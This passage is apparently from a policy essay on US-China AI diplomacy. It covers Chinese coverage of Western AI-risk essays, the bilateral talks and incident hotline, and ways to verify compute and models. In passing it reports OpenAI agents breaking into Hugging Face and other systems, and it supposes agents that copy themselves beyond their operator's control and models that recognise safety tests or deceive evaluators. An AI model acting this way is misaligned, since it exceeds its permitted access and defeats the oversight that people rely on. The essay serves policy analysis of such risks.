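
- *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's case for American dominance
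- *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which argues that states may deter each other from building superintelligence
- *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a scenario in which the United States and China race towards superintelligence
- *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay on the risks of powerful AI

Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four texts, yet only 43% of the Chinese sources mentioned it. The share was 60% among sources on *AI 2027* and 18% among those on Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities" in its translation.

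The essays were freely available in China and some sources discussed the passages about China openly, so the study's author thinks individual editors made most of the cuts without instructions from the state. Editors may have wanted to avoid political trouble. They may also have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics.

As a result, many Chinese readers got the warning about AI without the accusation about China. Amodei's essay and *AI 2027* together probably had more than a million readers in China, and discussions of them on the question-and-answer site Zhihu drew up to 280,000 views. An engineer who learned about loss of control this way had little reason to dismiss it as an American trick. The omissions also left that engineer poorly informed about how much Americans distrust China.

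The study found that 85% of the sources took no position on the essays, so it doesn't show how many Chinese readers agreed with them. It also covers technology media much better than government. State-affiliated outlets barely discussed the essays, though officials can read the originals. The author infers that China has no coherent, state-led narrative about transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society), because the essays were freely available, widely covered and not systematically politicised. But the study came out four months before the foreign ministry attacked Amodei's later essay, and editors may be warier now.

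Western warnings may still influence Chinese policy. The study cites Sheehan's research, which found that academics, journalists and company researchers in China interpret foreign debates and use them to shape regulation. This would fit with TC260's latest framework, which draws on industry reports to describe models that deceive evaluators.

### Would China act differently if Westerners spoke differently?

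A simpler explanation is that Chinese policy follows domestic aims and would be much the same if nobody in the West had called China careless. The party wants to control political speech, spread AI through the economy and depend less on foreign technology. Scott Kennedy, an adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see "multiple races" where Americans see one, and care most about using AI in areas such as manufacturing and robotics. Sullivan thought Chinese officials found the risk of losing control of AI rather abstract because they didn't expect to use it in the ways that worried Americans.

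Domestic concerns are also enough to explain many of China's rules, without assuming that China was reacting to Western essays. Examples include the early focus on content and the restrictions on agents after OpenClaw spread.

The events of September 2026 fit this explanation better than the loop. On the day the foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering, TC260 published its most detailed warning yet about loss of control. Six days later, Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI risks with Bessent in New York. But officials must have planned the warning and the meeting well in advance, so they show only that hostile words don't immediately stop China from working on safety.

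American policy has clearly had some effect. China's negotiators have raised export controls in talks about AI risk, and TC260 lists them among the dangers of AI. The controls also leave Chinese developers with fewer chips, which they need for safety tests as well as training. If distrust is making Chinese AI less safe, the main cause is probably measures like these. In that case, friendlier language would change little while the controls stayed in place, though the controls might still be justified for other reasons.

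Distrust may do more damage to how each side judges the other. Sheehan told the Los Angeles Times that many people in the American AI world can't believe China isn't aiming for human-level AI, and wonder whether its focus on applications hides a secret programme "in the mountains somewhere". Someone who thinks this way will dismiss Chinese statements of restraint as a trick and take any stated ambition as proof. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, has a simpler doubt. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different goal.

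American officials fear traps too. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing claims to be behind and wins concessions. Some in Washington believe this happened when China joined the World Trade Organization and when it negotiated with President Obama over cyberattacks.

### The talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi discussed the dangers of AI in November 2023 at Woodside, California, and authorised the first government talks on them. A large American delegation went to Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The Chinese negotiators may have suspected a trap, or they may just have wanted to discuss the problem they thought was real.

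That November, in Peru, the two leaders agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not ban AI from nuclear command systems, so software could still help detect a missile launch or sort through warnings. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban is unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on red lines within those systems and to bring in other nuclear powers.

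Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but found that it preferred a more hands-off approach. The two governments held no further formal talks on AI risk for two years after Geneva.

Anthropic's Mythos model changed this in the spring of 2026. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions of an emergency channel. Remler said many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair". Mythos could break into computer systems, and it apparently did more to restart the talks than years of argument about hypothetical models. Because it was American, Chinese officials could fear it without accepting any criticism of their own companies.

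Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May, and the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue. Bessent said its aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off, which suggests a wider agenda. Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18.

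Bessent and He held the first round on 20 September, during trade talks in New York. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism. In an interview reported in Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026), Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a hotline for AI incidents and wanted to work out protocols on runaway agents and non-state actors. He also blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said labs could slow down whenever they liked.

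On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel, and said the next round would take place by November (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). It also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement.

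On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

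Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither side put this in a written statement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account calls for keeping AI under human control but mentions no limits on military systems. The Centrum.cz article also notes that Bessent did not say whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike.

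Trump said safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" would be positive, but when reporters asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, as iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but is much vaguer.

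The AI dialogue round due by November was separate from the leaders' summit in Shenzhen. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report from 21 November, said the two sides had confirmed the round for 27 November. That date comes from one newspaper, and neither government seems to have published anything since about whether the meeting took place or what it produced. The leaders have another chance to make progress in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

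After two and a half years, no agreement from these talks limits what either country's companies may build or requires them to test it.

### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but it exists mainly as an announcement. Ten days before the reported date of the November round, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

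If, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital network instead of Hugging Face, Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated agents attacking from American systems. Xiao warns that one country could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack, and the investigators could easily have done so. A hotline would not have helped much at first, because OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, and until then the US government would have had nothing to report.

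A government can't warn others about an accident it hasn't heard of, so companies first have to report accidents to their own government. China already requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents, while the United States has no comprehensive federal equivalent. If Chinese companies obey their rules, the Chinese government might therefore learn about an accident in China sooner than the American government would learn about one in the United States.

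Reporting duties don't help if a company hasn't noticed its own accident. The victim often knows first, so governments should be able to use the channel to ask questions as well as send warnings. In the hospital example, a Chinese official could have sent the attackers' network addresses to Washington on the first day and asked whether an American company recognised them.

The two countries also need a threshold for reporting incidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and an official who received a separate alert for each might soon stop reading them. If only incidents with mass casualties counted, the first warning might come too late. A workable rule might cover any agent that breaks into a system in the other country, any agent that copies itself beyond its operator's control, and any attack on infrastructure, whatever the cause. This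 rule would exclude the Tencent agents that pestered a map service.

Bessent and He are economic officials and are unlikely to examine server logs themselves during an overnight incident. The people who answer the channel need technical training and permission to call a laboratory directly. CAISI would be a natural choice on the American side, and the national cyber emergency team that warned about OpenClaw on the Chinese side. Officials at both would need to know each other before a crisis. Kelly and colleagues argue in their title that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".

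Protecting sensitive information is probably the hardest requirement. An alert about an agent that used an unknown software flaw could reveal the flaw to the other country's spies. A Chinese company might fear that its report would become evidence for American sanctions, while an American company might fear revealing how its best model works. A first alert could therefore give only the time of the incident, the systems affected, the addresses involved and the steps that would stop the damage, without describing the model or its training. The receiving side could check most of the alert against its own records, so it wouldn't have to take the sender's word.

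The governments could also agree not to punish a company based on what it reported through the channel. That promise would be hard to keep if the accident had killed people, and Schaefer expects China to close itself off after a major incident anyway.

Military channels between the two countries have a mixed record. A 1998 agreement set up regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air. China suspended them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* reports that the meetings resumed in April 2024 and have been held twice a year since. A separate group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

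These meetings can continue for decades, but the two sides held none for 20 months when relations were bad and they might have needed them most. The AI channel could be just as fragile because it is part of the trade talks, and the two countries have yet to settle the future of their tariff truce. The technical contacts would be easier to keep going during a dispute over soybeans or Taiwan if they were separate from the trade talks.

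### What each side could check

An incident channel requires each side to share bad news. Conditional restraint is much more demanding, because a country that stops has to know that its rival has stopped too.

| What a government wants to know | What it can check from outside | What it can't see without access |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power its rival has | Large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment in satellite images, and records of legal chip sales | Smuggled chips, and capacity rented through other companies |
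| Whether a large training run is under way | Very little, since serving customers also uses chips and electricity | What the chips are calculating |
| Whether an open-weight model is safe | Almost anything about the released model, by running its own tests | Whether the developer ran any tests before release |
| Whether a closed or in-house model is safe | Published results and, for a public service, the answers it gives | How the model behaves without filters, or whether an in-house model exists |

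Computing power is the easiest of these to measure. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in China's draft export controls, would need about 2.9 million chip-days if each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and runs at 40% of that speed in practice. That is roughly 96 days on 30,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, those chips might draw about 40 megawatts, as much as a small town, and satellite images and power records would probably reveal a site of that size.

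A determined cheat could spread the same run over ten sites with 3,000 chips each, so that every site looked like an ordinary data centre. The connections between sites would slow the work, though. Any fixed limit on computing power also weakens as methods improve. If developers halve the computing power they need for a given capability each year, a run of 10²⁶ calculations will achieve what would have taken twice as many a year earlier and four times as many two years earlier.

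Even if inspectors knew where the chips were, they would need records from inside the data centers to tell what the chips were being used for. If OpenAI or Alibaba stopped training models tomorrow, it would still have to serve millions of customers from the same buildings, and their electricity use might hardly change.

Under one method, a developer would save sealed copies of a model at regular points during training. Inspectors could later repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run to see whether they got the same result. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, checking 60 of them would catch at least one about 95% of the time. But the inspectors would need the training data and code, which companies guard closely, so the checks would have to happen somewhere that both sides considered secure. Even perfect checks would miss any run that the developer hadn't declared.

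An inspector can confirm a model's score on a safety test, but the model may have recognised the test and behaved unusually well, or the developer may have handed over a weaker version. A digital fingerprint of the weights can prove that two copies are identical, so an inspector can check whether a publicly released model is the one that was tested. This doesn't work for a model that never leaves the company, because the inspector has no other copy to compare it with.

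American and British testers can examine many Chinese models in detail without asking Beijing, because the weights are open, but Chinese testers can't do the same with the best American models. The reciprocity Cai wants would therefore require American companies to open up more than Chinese ones, at least for released models, and American officials who think China steals technology will be reluctant to allow that. Beijing could reduce the imbalance by restricting open releases, but this would also make Chinese AI harder to verify.

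Imperfect verification can still be useful if it catches cheating before the cheater gains too much from it. With a lead of six or seven months, the United States could tolerate a violation that gave China an extra month, as long as inspectors noticed it in time. That margin would shrink if the United States had already given up most of its lead as part of the deal, or if AI began to speed up its own development, because a month of secret progress might then equal a year of progress at today's pace. China would have less margin from the start, since a secret American violation would leave it even further behind.

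### Proposals that work without trust

Some safety measures help the country that takes them whatever its rival does. OpenAI had good reasons to fix the weaknesses in its test environments even if no Chinese company fixed its own. Monitoring AI agents inside a company and requiring companies to report accidents to their own government also help regardless of what the other country does. Giving away methods for controlling AI, as Rendall and colleagues suggest, also requires little trust.

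Other commitments need little enforcement because each side benefits from keeping them. Neither government wants faulty software to start a nuclear war, so both have a reason to honour the 2024 statement even though neither can inspect the other's command systems. The Shenzhen understanding on conventional forces is less secure. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, and neither side could check during a battle whether the other was waiting.

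Xiao calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggests narrower work, such as exchanges on evaluation, shared definitions and exercises that the two countries run in parallel. These carry little risk because each side can judge the results for itself. If China sends a test for deceptive behaviour, American researchers can run it and see whether it works. Tests for biological weapons risks are less suitable, because a good question may reveal dangerous information.

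A limit on publishing weights would be unusually easy to verify, because a company can't publish a model secretly and both governments can test whether any published model crosses an agreed line. The limit would also serve the aim Bessent announced in May of keeping powerful models from terrorists and criminals. But almost all the burden would fall on Chinese companies, which compete by giving their models away. Beijing would want something in return, most obviously a limit on the powerful models that American companies use in-house, and China would have no way to verify that limit.
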